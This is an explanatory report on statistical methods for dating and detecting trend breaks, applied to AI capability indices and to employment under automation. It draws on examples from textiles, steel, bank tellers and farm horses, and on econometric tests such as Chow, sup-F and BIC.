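# Detecting Early When Trends in AI Capability and Employment Break

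## What is a trend break, and what would an early warning have to do?

A trend break, which statisticians call a structural break, is a lasting change in the process that generates a series of figures or in the relationship between two series. Economists mostly study breaks in past data, while engineers develop ways to detect them quickly in factories, power grids and computer networks. Both kinds of work are relevant to whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems are improving faster than they used to and whether AI has begun to reduce employment.

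Employment is the older case. Machines have taken over a great deal of human work since 1950, yet according to an older article in the magazine Reason, the number of employed Americans rose from about 58 million that year to nearly 149 million when the article was written. The economist David Autor said in a talk (Amara, *Will automation take away all our jobs?*) that the employed share of US adults was higher in 2016 than in 1890 and had risen in almost every decade between. Automation does replace workers, but Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, attributes this rise largely to the ways it also complements them and raises demand for them. For more than a century, predictions that jobs would keep growing alongside machines were usually right.

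The newer case turned out differently. The research organization Epoch AI combines many AI tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The highest ECI score rose by about 8.3 points a year until April 2024, then by about 15.5 points a year until the end of 2025. A forecaster who had extended the earlier line would have been about 12 points too low by December 2025, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out eleven months apart.

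### Kinds of break

The invented series below all start in the same way, with growth of 2 per period. Any break comes after period 4.

| Series | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 |
| Temporary deviation | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 98 | 110 | 112 |
| Level shift | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 98 | 100 | 102 |
| Slope change | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 110 | 114 | 118 |
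| Trend reversal | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 104 | 102 | 100 |

A level shift is a one-time jump, up or down, after which the old growth resumes from the new level. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate, as in the ECI. A trend reversal is a break after which the series moves in the opposite direction. In a temporary deviation, the series returns to its old path, so it is not a structural break. The temporary deviation and the level shift are identical in period 5 and can be told apart only in period 6.

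One equation covers every row except the temporary deviation:

y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t) + e(t)

Here T is the breakpoint, the last period of the old regime, and D(t) is 0 through T and 1 afterwards. The starting level is a, the old growth rate is b, and e(t) is noise, which the table leaves out. In a level shift, c is not zero (it is −10 in the table). In a slope change, d is not zero (it is +2 in the table). If b + d has the opposite sign from b, the trend has reversed. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) uses a more general version, a regression that allows any number of breaks and has different coefficients in each regime.

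A break can also occur in the relationship between two series. Suppose the number of machines in an economy runs 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 100 while the number of jobs follows the "no break" row. At first, every 10 extra machines come with 2 extra jobs. After period 4, every 20 do. The relationship has changed, but nobody could tell from the jobs figures alone. If jobs fell as machines were added, the relationship would have reversed, which is what people fear when they say that this time automation will be different.

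A series can become more or less volatile without any change in its average path. Such a break need not move the central forecast, as Hansen's *Structural Breaks* (2012) points out, but it changes how wide the range around the forecast should be. A single sharp breakpoint is also a simplification. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations in AI may be more gradual, in which case an exact break date is only an approximation.

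### Dating, catching and predicting

"Detecting a break" can mean three different tasks. Dating means testing whether a break happened in a fixed set of past data and estimating when. Monitoring means testing again each time a new observation arrives, to detect a break in progress. Predicting means warning of a break before it happens.

Specialists treat the first two separately. Casini and Perron cover only methods that test a given sample retrospectively. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods that work as data come in and leaves out the retrospective ones. Dating itself involves both testing for a break of unknown timing and estimating when it occurred, which *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists as separate innovations.

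Epoch AI's result for the ECI is a respectable example of dating a break. Its best estimate of the breakpoint is 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. But the analysis used data up to December 2025, twenty months after the estimated date. There are good reasons to doubt that the same method, run in the summer of 2024, would have detected the break.

Dating a trend break relies on evidence from both sides of it. In a 2012 lecture, Hansen recommends searching for breakpoints only in the middle 70% of the sample, because estimates near either end are misleading. The standard tests have little power to detect breaks in the last stretch of data, which Hansen calls a critical period for forecasting. Epoch AI likewise searched only between the 10th and 90th percentiles of its dates. Any such search skips the most recent data, where an early warning would have to come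 from.

The ECI figures illustrate the difficulty. Three months after the break, the new trend was less than 2 points above the old one, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for the score of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May, was almost 13 points wide. By the end of 2025, the trends were 12 points apart and there were many more models to compare, so the break was far easier to see.

Repeated checking also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run every month for two years on fresh, independent data, has a 71% chance of raising at least one. Monthly re-tests of a growing series share most of their data, which lowers that figure, but it stays well above 5%. Monitoring therefore needs stricter thresholds than a one-time test, and these delay the detection of a real break.

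Predicting a break is harder still. The first four columns of the table are the same in every row, so a forecaster could not work out which row comes next by analyzing those four numbers. The information has to come from outside the series, either from another indicator that moves earlier or from a theory of what sustains the trend and what would end it. Being good at dating breaks provides neither. Even when a break has already happened, there is "no good theory" of how to forecast in its presence, according to Hansen's lecture.

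An early warning is a monitoring result or a prediction. It has to distinguish a lasting change from temporary ones, using the figures available at the time, and come soon enough for someone to act on it. It also has to be right often enough that people will act on it.

### False alarms and delay

A test for a break starts from the assumption that nothing has changed. This assumption is called the null hypothesis, and in the equation above it means that c and d are both zero. The test then measures how badly the data fit the assumption and signals a break if the misfit passes a threshold.

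An early warning system can signal a break when none has happened (a false alarm) or fail to signal a real one (a miss). The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real break of a given size. Power depends on the size of the break relative to the noise and on the amount of data, so a test that finds no break may just have been too weak to detect one.

In monitoring, false alarms and missed breaks both depend on time. Most methods will raise a false alarm by chance if they run long enough, so statisticians describe a method by its average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. A method that misses a real break this month may still catch it next month, so the usual measure of performance is the detection delay, the time between the break and the signal.

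An example from Xie and colleagues shows how the two conflict. They generated random observations with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (typical scatter) of 1. From observation 500 onward, they raised the average to 0.1, a change too small to see on a plot.

The method detects the change with a running score. Each observation x adds 0.1x − 0.005 to the score, which resets to zero whenever it falls below zero. Before the change, each observation lowers the score by 0.005 on average, so the score stays near zero. After the change, each observation raises it by 0.005 on average, so the score begins to climb. The method signals a break when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

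With a threshold of 2, the signal came 60 observations after the change. The score would have reached a threshold of 1 sooner, but on this series noise alone pushed it past 1 at observation 112, long before the change. A higher threshold prevents more false alarms but also delays the detection of a real change.

The delay of 60 was lucky. Over many such series, a standard approximation gives these averages:

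| Threshold | Observations before a false alarm | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 190 | about 90 |
| 2 | about 1,040 | about 250 |

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, used a different method on a series with the same shift. Their method tracks the probability that the change has already happened and waits for it to reach 0.8, which took around 500 observations. They also note that anyone can achieve a delay of zero by declaring a change before it happens, but this is a false alarm. A claim to have spotted a break early therefore means little without a count of the times the same method, or the same person, announced a break that never came.

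With monthly figures, 60 observations take five years to collect and 250 take more than twenty. A shift of a tenth of the usual scatter is very small, and larger breaks show up much sooner. But judging by this example, a subtle change in the job market is unlikely to be obvious within a few months.

### The two kinds of data

Measures of AI capability, such as the ECI and METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete), produce few observations, at irregular intervals. Epoch AI's analysis covered 149 models released over four years, but the trend is based on only the 17 that set a new record on the ECI.

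Labor statistics come out every month and go back decades, but they rise and fall with the business cycle and are later revised. The revisions can be large enough to turn a gain into a loss. In January 2026 FRED's *All Employees, Total Nonfarm (PAYEMS)*, the payroll series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, showed a gain of 50,000 US jobs for December 2025. By March the bank's archive, ALFRED, showed a loss of 17,000 for the same month. Someone monitoring employment has to work with real-time data, the figures as they stood on the day, while someone dating a past break usually has the revised figures, which is another reason methods look better in hindsight than they would in real time.

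The latest US jobs report, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), released on December 4, 2026, showed that payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), and revisions took another 78,000 jobs off the two previous months. This could be the start of a trend reversal, but it could as easily be noise. FRED's July figures show that payrolls fell by 156,000 in February 2026 and rose by 214,000 in March. The unemployment rate was 4.0%, half a point lower than a year earlier.

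### A break and its cause

Even if the November figure does mark a break, that would not show that AI caused it. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to interest rates and inflation. A test for a break compares the numbers before and after a date, so anything else that changed around that date could explain the difference. For instance, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply that same year. Either could explain a break in hiring around the end of 2022, and dating the break more precisely would not help much, because both would probably take months to affect hiring.

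The same problem arises with the ECI. Epoch AI says the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. But OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the best estimate of the breakpoint and just outside its 90% interval. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds a similar mismatch in METR's data, where the faster trend begins around February or March 2024 and includes several models without this kind of reasoning.

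Epoch AI has since used newer data to compare the two groups of models, and finds that record-setting reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. The comparison is useful for measuring how far the groups differ, but because it divides the models by the suspected cause, it doesn't show whether an analysis of the data alone would have placed the break in September.

The measurements may also have changed more than AI did. *General capability and capabilities generally*, another forum post, argues that benchmarks are partly a product of the models they test, so the acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon could be a shared artefact. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Telling these explanations apart requires another kind of evidence, such as a comparison group that the suspected cause did not affect.

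## Why has employment often grown alongside automation, and what ended that growth?

When a machine lets each worker produce more, an industry needs fewer workers for the same output. But it will still add workers if customers respond to lower prices by buying a lot more. The economist James Bessen has worked out how much more they have to buy, which explains how job growth can turn into job loss while the technology keeps improving at the same pace.

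### How demand decides

Let A be output per worker (productivity) and D the quantity that customers buy. The industry then needs L = D/A workers. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, assumes that competition passes the savings on to customers, so if wages stay the same, doubling A halves the price. How much more people then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% fall in price. If e is constant, purchases are proportional to A^e, and employment is therefore proportional to

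A^e / A = A^(e − 1)

If productivity grows by 3% a year, purchases in an industry with e = 1.5 grow by about 4.5% a year and employment by about 1.5%. In an industry with e = 0.5, purchases grow by only 1.5% and employment falls by about 1.5%. By the time productivity has doubled, after 23 years, the first industry has 41% more workers and the second has 29% fewer. Faster productivity growth would speed up both changes without reversing either.

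But e can change as the price falls. When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most, such as a first set of clothes, and a price cut leads to many new purchases. Once people have enough clothes and curtains, a further cut leads to few. Bessen proves that e is above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low prices for several common distributions of how much people value a product.

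In the simplest of these, the exponential distribution, e is proportional to the price. Here is an invented industry that starts with e = 4 and has steady productivity growth of 3% a year:

| Year | Elasticity | Employment growth per year | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | +9% | 100 |
| 23 | 2 | +3% | 370 |
| 47 | 1 | 0 | 500 |
| 70 | 0.5 | −1.5% | 410 |
| 94 | 0.25 | −2.3% | 270 |

Employment grows for 47 years and then shrinks, although nothing unusual happens to the technology in year 47. A forecaster could get early warning by tracking the growth rate of employment, which sinks toward zero for decades, or by comparing purchases with prices, which would show the elasticity approaching 1. Noting only that jobs had grown every year would give no warning. Real data are much noisier, and a war or a depression can hide a slowdown for years.

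### Textiles, steel and cars

Bessen tested the idea on three US industries, measuring output in yards of cloth, tons of raw steel, and numbers of cars and trucks.

| Industry | Productivity growth | First elasticity | Last elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.9% a year, 1820–1995 | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 2.4% a year, 1860–1982 | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 1.4% a year, 1910–2007 | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

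During the 19th century, productivity in cotton textiles rose almost 30-fold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the mills needed more workers. Later, demand grew more slowly than productivity, and employment fell. Between 1950 and 2011, the number of production workers dropped from 350,000 to 16,000 in textile mills and from 550,000 to 100,000 in steelworks. In a later summary, Bessen notes that productivity in both industries grew about as fast when jobs were increasing as when they were disappearing.

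Bessen estimates that rising productivity without enough new demand, rather than imports, accounts for 71% of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011 and 80% of the steel jobs. For textile jobs lost since 1995, the share is 35%, and he attributes most of the other losses in that period to foreign competition in clothing.

The model fits the consumption data very closely, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because productivity and consumption both rose fairly smoothly for a century or more, and a plain quadratic curve fits cotton and steel almost as well. More importantly, Bessen fitted his curves to data from both sides of each peak. That is a good way to explain a past reversal, but it doesn't show that someone with only the early data could have predicted one.

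Bessen also used newer data to test whether computers led to greater job losses in manufacturing, as they should have if demand for manufactured goods is closer to saturation than demand for services. Between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with job losses of about 3% a year in manufacturing and extra job growth of about 1% a year elsewhere. When he controlled for lasting differences between industries, the gap between manufacturing and other sectors remained, but the association outside manufacturing also turned negative. The claim that computers add jobs is therefore less well supported than the prediction that manufacturing would do worse.

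### Bank tellers

Bank tellers are the best-known modern example of jobs surviving automation, but people kept citing them for years after the example stopped being true.

US banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s. The country had just under 300,000 tellers in 1970, according to the Ford School at the University of Michigan. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000, and the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000 (Econlife, 2015). Bessen (2015) explains why in *Toil and Technology*. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. That made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

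With 43% more branches and 35% fewer tellers in each, urban banks would have ended up with 7% fewer tellers, so the overall growth in teller jobs must have come partly from somewhere else. Autor adds that deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, so cash machines explain only part of that increase.

Then the number of tellers fell by 44%, from 607,960 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* to 339,200 in 2025. Even in hindsight, when the decline began depends on which data series is used. The bureau's count of all tellers had already dropped by 8% between 2006 and 2010. The number of full-time tellers, in FRED's *Employed full time*, was 342,000 in 2007 and 332,000 in 2010, then fell to 283,000 in a single year. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, uses the full-time figures to date the decline to after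 2010 and to rule out the financial crisis as its cause, but the broader count makes that less certain.

Oks argues that cash machines took over some of a branch's work, while mobile banking removed the need to visit one. This is plausible, but branch closures can't explain the early years of the decline in teller jobs. According to Brookings, the US had slightly more bank branches in 2017 than in 2007. By 2018 it had only 472,000 tellers, so until then the decline came mainly from branches employing fewer tellers. Brookings used these figures to argue that the jobs had survived.

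The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year forecasts for each occupation, which makes it possible to see what careful forecasters expected. These come from the *Tellers* entry in its 2008–09 handbook, the 2012 edition of *Tellers*, a report in Metro and the 2026 edition of *Tellers*:

| Starting year | Tellers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 608,000 | 689,000 by 2016 |
| 2010 | 560,000 | 567,300 by 2020 |
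| 2014 | 520,000 | 480,000 by 2024 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 294,500 by 2035 |

The bureau knew what could end the growth but badly misjudged how soon. The first of these editions already expected electronic banking to reduce the need for tellers "in the long run", and the 2012 edition named mobile banking and slower branch growth as threats. Job numbers were no help in predicting the decline, since full-time teller employment rose by 11% in 2007, the year it peaked. Changes in how customers did their banking provided earlier evidence.

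### Horses

Horses went through a more extreme version of this. In a passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee write that the number of horses and mules in the US grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railroads replaced the stagecoach. Railroads were a substitute for horses on long journeys but a complement to them on short ones, since horses carried goods and passengers to and from the station.

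The internal combustion engine could eventually do nearly all the work that horses and mules did on farms. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, puts their number at almost 26 million in 1920, close to the all-time peak, and less than 3.4 million in 1958. Csorba's figures imply a fall of about 3% a year until 1940, 6% a year in the 1940s and 10% a year after that. The decline was slowest in its first two decades, which makes such a break harder to detect early from the numbers alone.

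Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that US farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954. When the number of horses and mules began to decline, there were still around a hundred of them for every tractor. Early tractors were too clumsy to weed between rows of growing crops, and the first general-purpose model that could went on sale in 1924. A forecaster in 1920 would have learned more from a list of the jobs tractors could not yet do, and from how fast that list was shrinking, than from a century of horse counts.

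Counts of horses overstated how much farms still used them. In 1956, about 85% of the horses and mules on farms still did at least a day's farm work, but two-thirds of the farms that used them did so on fewer than ten days a year. Human workers' hours could similarly fall before the number of people employed does.

### Lost tasks and new ones

Bessen's formula covers one industry at a time and assumes that machines make workers more productive without replacing them entirely. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat the whole economy as a collection of tasks. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines (displacement), but technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines (reinstatement). Labor does well when reinstatement keeps up with displacement, or when automation makes the economy so much richer that demand for the remaining work grows.

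Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimated both displacement and reinstatement in the US. They measured changes in the share of each industry's income that goes to workers, then removed the changes that wages and the cost of capital could explain. They counted the remaining change as displacement if the share had fallen over five years and as reinstatement if it had risen.

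| Period | Displacement | Reinstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% a year | +0.47% a year |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% a year | +0.35% a year |

The two effects balanced for forty years, then fell out of balance. *The Wrong Kind of AI* attributes stagnating labor demand to the shift toward automation and warns that AI development is continuing in that direction.

These estimates are indirect because nobody observed the tasks themselves. Anything else that lowers labor's share of income, such as weaker competition between firms, can look like displacement. The US had many more jobs in 2017 than in 1987, so the change did not end job growth. If this account is right, trouble should appear first in labor's share of income and in wages, though it would appear late because the estimates use five-year averages.

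Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation hurts workers most when it raises productivity only a little, because it then creates little extra demand to make up for the lost tasks. Bessen counters that productivity in textiles and steel grew just as fast when those industries were losing jobs as when they were adding them. His evidence is strong for single industries but weaker for the whole economy, where people who save money on cloth spend it on something else.

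### Wages that rise until they fall

In some models, automation helps workers for a long time and then stops helping them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation they require and assumes that machines take them over in order, starting with those that require the least. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks left, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces the supply of machines and buildings and leaves too many people competing for the remaining tasks.

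A simplified model shows the shape. Suppose that all tasks are equally important, machines do a share s of them, and there are k units of capital per worker. The wage is then

w = [k(1 − s)/s]^s

With capital k fixed at 10, the wage is 1 when nothing is automated. It rises to 2.1 when machines do 20% of the tasks and 3.2 at 50%, then falls to 2.1 at 80% and 1 at 91%. Workers gain at first because they can concentrate on fewer tasks, but later they crowd into the few that remain, which lowers the wage. With more capital, the wage peaks at a higher share of automated tasks.

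A wage of 2.1 can occur near the start of the process or near the end. Labor's share of income is more informative because in this model it equals 1 − s, which falls from the outset, long before wages do. But it would fall in the same way if capital grew fast enough to keep wages rising, so a falling share is a reason to worry but doesn't establish that wages will fall.

Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which one badly done task spoils the rest. The name comes from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. This dependence between tasks can protect workers from automation and then suddenly stop protecting them. In an invented example, a worker has ten hours for five tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the five qualities multiplied together. Without machines, the worker spends two hours on each task, and output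 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32.

If a machine can do any of the tasks at quality 5, the firm does best to automate four and have the worker spend all ten hours on the fifth. The worker then adds 3,125 to output compared with full automation. This contribution rises to 8,192 at machine quality 8 and falls to zero at quality 10.

The worker's AI exposure was already 80% at quality 5, when their contribution was about a hundred times what it had been without machines. Exposure alone is therefore a poor guide to who will lose work, at least in jobs like this one. Knowing how machines compare with people on the last task that people still do would be more useful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that demand for labor fell between 2010 and 2023 in tasks with higher AI exposure, but whole jobs can fare differently from the tasks within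 them. A later section covers employment in exposed occupations since 2023.

### How much a long record is worth

If a relationship has held for 100 years and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it breaks in the next ten years is 10/111, or about 9%, according to a rule of thumb called Laplace's rule of succession. The chance is lower when the record is longer.

The rule assumes that a break is equally likely every year, but that isn't true in the models above, where the elasticity keeps falling or the list of human tasks keeps shrinking. The invented industry's record of job growth is longest in year 46, just before the growth ends. A long record is good evidence against a break only if it includes conditions like those that are coming. Horses were still needed after the railroad arrived, for example, but that was weak evidence that they would still be needed once a machine could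 pull a plow.

Human workers have fared better than horses, and there is a strong case that new work will keep appearing. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared census lists of job titles going back to 1940 and found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. People in 1940 could not have named most of those jobs, so our inability to name the jobs of 2060 is weak evidence that there won't be any. If AI makes people richer and speeds up invention, it should also create new things for them to want.

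*AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) finds that of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only one, elevator operator, disappeared because of automation. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht) argues that people have a great many jobs, whereas horses basically had one. Demand for human labor would reach zero only if no spending anywhere paid for human work at any point in the supply chain.

That last argument sets the bar too high, since wages and employment could fall a long way without reaching zero. *New Frontiers* itself found that new work grew where technology complemented people and shrank where it replaced them. Since 1980, replacement has done more damage than before, but complementing people has not brought more benefit. Bessen limited his optimism to "the next 10 or 20 years", a period that ends between 2028 and 2038. After that, he wrote, markets might become saturated, or AI might replace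 many more occupations completely.

The main weakness in the argument that new work will sustain employment is that people got the new jobs of the past because no machine could do them. An AI that learned new tasks as quickly as people do could take new jobs from the start, however many there were. Detecting this early would require tracking whether firms hire people for new kinds of work. Official lists of job titles are updated much too slowly for that, since the Census Bureau revises its list only about once a decade.

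## How do statisticians test for a break in past data?

Two counts of US bank tellers suggest different dates for the start of the decline, and the graphs alone won't show which dips were noise. To test for a break, statisticians fit one model to the whole series, then fit separate models to the data before and after a possible breakpoint. Two models always fit at least as well as one, so they test whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce.

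### When the date is known

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard version of this test in 1960. Suppose a company changes its hiring software after month 4 and hires these numbers of people over eight months:

5, 7, 6, 6, 3, 5, 4, 4

The average for all eight months is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 12. The averages for the two halves are 6 and 4, and the squared distances from those add up to 2 + 2 = 4. The test statistic is

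F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squares for the single fit, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two parts, n is the number of observations, and k is the number of coefficients that may change (here only the average, so k = 1). The top line measures how much the fit improves, and the bottom line estimates the noise. In this example, F = 8/(4/6) = 12. If nothing had changed and the noise were normal and independent, F would exceed 5.99 in only 5% of eight-month series. Since 12 is above that threshold, the test signals a break. In long series, the threshold falls to 3.84.

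For a growing series, the tester fits lines instead of averages, and k is 2 because both the level and the slope may change. The F formula assumes the noise is the same size before and after the break. Hansen prefers the closely related Wald test, which can allow the noise to differ in size.

The 5% false alarm rate holds only if the statistician chooses the date to test without looking at the data. For a hiring series, that date could be the release of ChatGPT. The rate would not hold for a month chosen because the graph drops there, since choosing it that way already involves searching the data for a break.

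### When the date is unknown

When the break date isn't known in advance, statisticians calculate F for every plausible date and keep the largest value. Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960, but nobody had a general way to set the threshold for declaring a break until Donald Andrews found one in 1993. Economists call this the Quandt-Andrews or sup-F test ("sup" is short for supremum, the largest value).

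In the hiring series, F is 1.7 for a break after month 2, then 4.0, 12, 1.3 and 1.7 for the months that follow. The test picks month 4. But the largest of several noisy numbers tends to be large even when nothing has happened, so the threshold has to rise. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, simulated the thresholds 100,000 times. For one coefficient and a 5% false alarm rate, they are:

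| Dates searched | Threshold |
|---|---|
| One date, chosen in advance | 3.84 |
| Middle 10% of the sample | 5.65 |
| Middle 40% | 7.47 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 |

The exact threshold is 3.84, and the simulation gave 3.79. Someone who searched the middle 70% of a long series but kept the threshold of 3.84 would find a break in about 40% of series that had none. Seventy unrelated tests would need a threshold of about 11.4, but the search needs a lower one because neighboring dates divide the data in almost the same way.

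These thresholds are for long series. The highest score in the hiring example is well above 8.68, but if the same eight numbers were put in random order, the highest score across the five dates would be at least 12 in 10% of cases.

The standard threshold can also mislead with real data. In his lecture, Hansen tested a model for forecasting US GDP, with seven coefficients and quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest Wald statistic was 27, just above the 1% threshold of 26.72, which looks like strong evidence of a break. Hansen then replaced the GDP figures with random noise of realistic size and repeated the whole search many times. He found a statistic that large in 10.6% of the runs, when the threshold implies under 1%. The threshold was unreliable with half a century of quarterly data, though it might have been reliable with two centuries of it.

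Andrews's thresholds are also valid only if the explanatory variables keep the same average and spread over time. Calendar time violates this condition because it always increases. A test for a change in a trend's slope, the change that matters for AI capability, therefore needs different thresholds, which statisticians usually compute by simulation.

### Why the search stops short of the present

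With 15% trimming at each end, a test does not check for breaks in the last 18 months of a ten-year monthly series, or in the last seven months of a four-year one. Someone who wants an early warning will be tempted to trim less.

Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, measured how trimming less of the sample affects the false alarm rate. He simulated series without breaks, modeled on 652 months of US manufacturing productivity, and tested them at a nominal 5% level. The false alarm rate was 5.9% with 15% trimming and 8.6% with 5% trimming. Starting the data later, so that recent months fall into the middle of the sample, does not help either. With 120 months of data and 20% trimming, the false alarm rate was about 9%, even though the search stopped 24 months before the end. The number of observations after the break is what matters, and neither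 change increases it.

A test can also detect a break correctly without dating it precisely. The best estimate of the date is the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. Hansen's estimate for the GDP model was the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gives a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Another gives an interval from 1981 to 2011, which leaves out the best estimate. Casini and Perron explain that the first method's intervals are too short when breaks are small, while the second method is more reliable but can produce intervals as long as the whole sample. When the two methods disagree this much, the break is weak or there wasn't one.

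Hansen found a far clearer break in the volatility of GDP. The variance of the errors fell by two-thirds around 1983, and the confidence interval for that date covers only three calendar quarters.

### Several breaks

A single-break test can miss a series that jumps up and later comes back down, because no single split fits the data much better than a constant average. Testing for several breaks solves this, but the number of possible breakpoint combinations grows quickly with the number of breaks, reaching about 183 million for five breaks in a ten-year monthly series.

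A 120-month series has only 7,260 possible segments, where a segment is any unbroken run of months. The algorithm in Bai and Perron (2003), *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, measures the misfit of each segment and finds the combination of segments with the lowest total. A computer can do this very quickly.

Adding breaks always improves the fit, so the tester needs a rule for when to stop. One option is to keep adding breaks until the next one fails a significance test. Casini and Perron warn that this often stops too early, for instance when two breaks cancel out. They recommend testing first for any number of breaks up to a limit such as five. Also, if a trend line's slope breaks several times, the first date found by adding breaks one at a time may not be close to any of the real ones, however long the series is.

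The other common rule is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for complexity:

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + p·ln(n)

Here S is the sum of squared errors for the whole model and p is the number of quantities estimated, including the break dates. Statisticians choose the model with the lowest BIC. For the hiring series, BIC is 5.3 with no break (one average) and 0.7 with one break (two averages and a date). If every segment must last at least two months, a second break would add 4.2 to the penalty without improving the fit, so the model with one break has the lowest BIC.

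BIC is convenient because it can compare models with different numbers of breaks at once, but it doesn't let the user set a false alarm rate. How heavily it should penalize each break date is also unclear. Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj (2010), in *Model Selection Criteria in Multivariate Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, derive penalties for models with breaks that differ from the usual BIC penalties. Casini and Perron report that simulations favor sequential tests over information criteria for choosing the number of breaks. A lower BIC for a model with a break is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, especially in a short series.

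### Breaks that are not there

All of these methods compare the apparent break with the noise, so their results depend on modeling the noise correctly. The most common mistake is to treat errors as independent when they persist. Unusually weak hiring in one month, for example, tends to continue into the next. Ten such months contain less information than ten independent ones, so a test that assumes independence can produce a false break from a run of weak months.

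If each error has a correlation of ρ with the one before, and the correlation fades at a steady rate, the variance of a long-run average is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times what the simple formula assumes. A Chow test for a change in the average, with a known date and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, then has these real rates:

| Correlation between successive errors | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 15% |
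| 0.5 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 65% |

A random walk is the extreme case. Each value equals the previous one plus a random step, so the series doesn't tend to return to any particular level. Stock prices behave roughly like this. The two halves of a random walk nearly always have different averages, even though the process generating it never changes. With 100 observations, a Chow test at the midpoint falsely signals a break about 85% of the time, and the rate approaches 100% with more data.

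Searching for the date makes this worse. *Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) found that the estimated break date for a random walk without a break tends to fall near the middle of the series, and *A Note on Spurious Break* (Bai, 1998) proved it. *Spurious number of breaks* (Nunes, Newbold and Kuan, 1996) found that BIC also selects too many breaks when a random walk has none. The same paper suggests that BIC can stand in for what someone would conclude by looking at a graph, which is a good reason not to judge breaks by eye.

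Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that standard tests can also lead statisticians to make the opposite mistake and take a steady trend with one real break for a random walk. A forecaster who makes this error will think the series is always drifting and may miss the one important change.

One remedy for random walks is to test the changes from one period to the next instead of the levels. This loses a lot of information if the series does return to a trend. Casini and Perron describe newer tests for a change in a trend that work whether the series is a random walk or returns to a trend. One of these takes a weighted average of a test on the levels and a test on the changes, with the weights depending on which description fits the data better.

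Correcting for persistent errors can make a test miss a real break. If the tester estimates the noise from a model without a break, a real break makes the errors look large and persistent, and the correction then treats the break as noise. In simulations that Casini and Perron cite, one such test's chance of detecting a break could fall to zero as the break grew. They recommend estimating the noise from a model that allows for the break.

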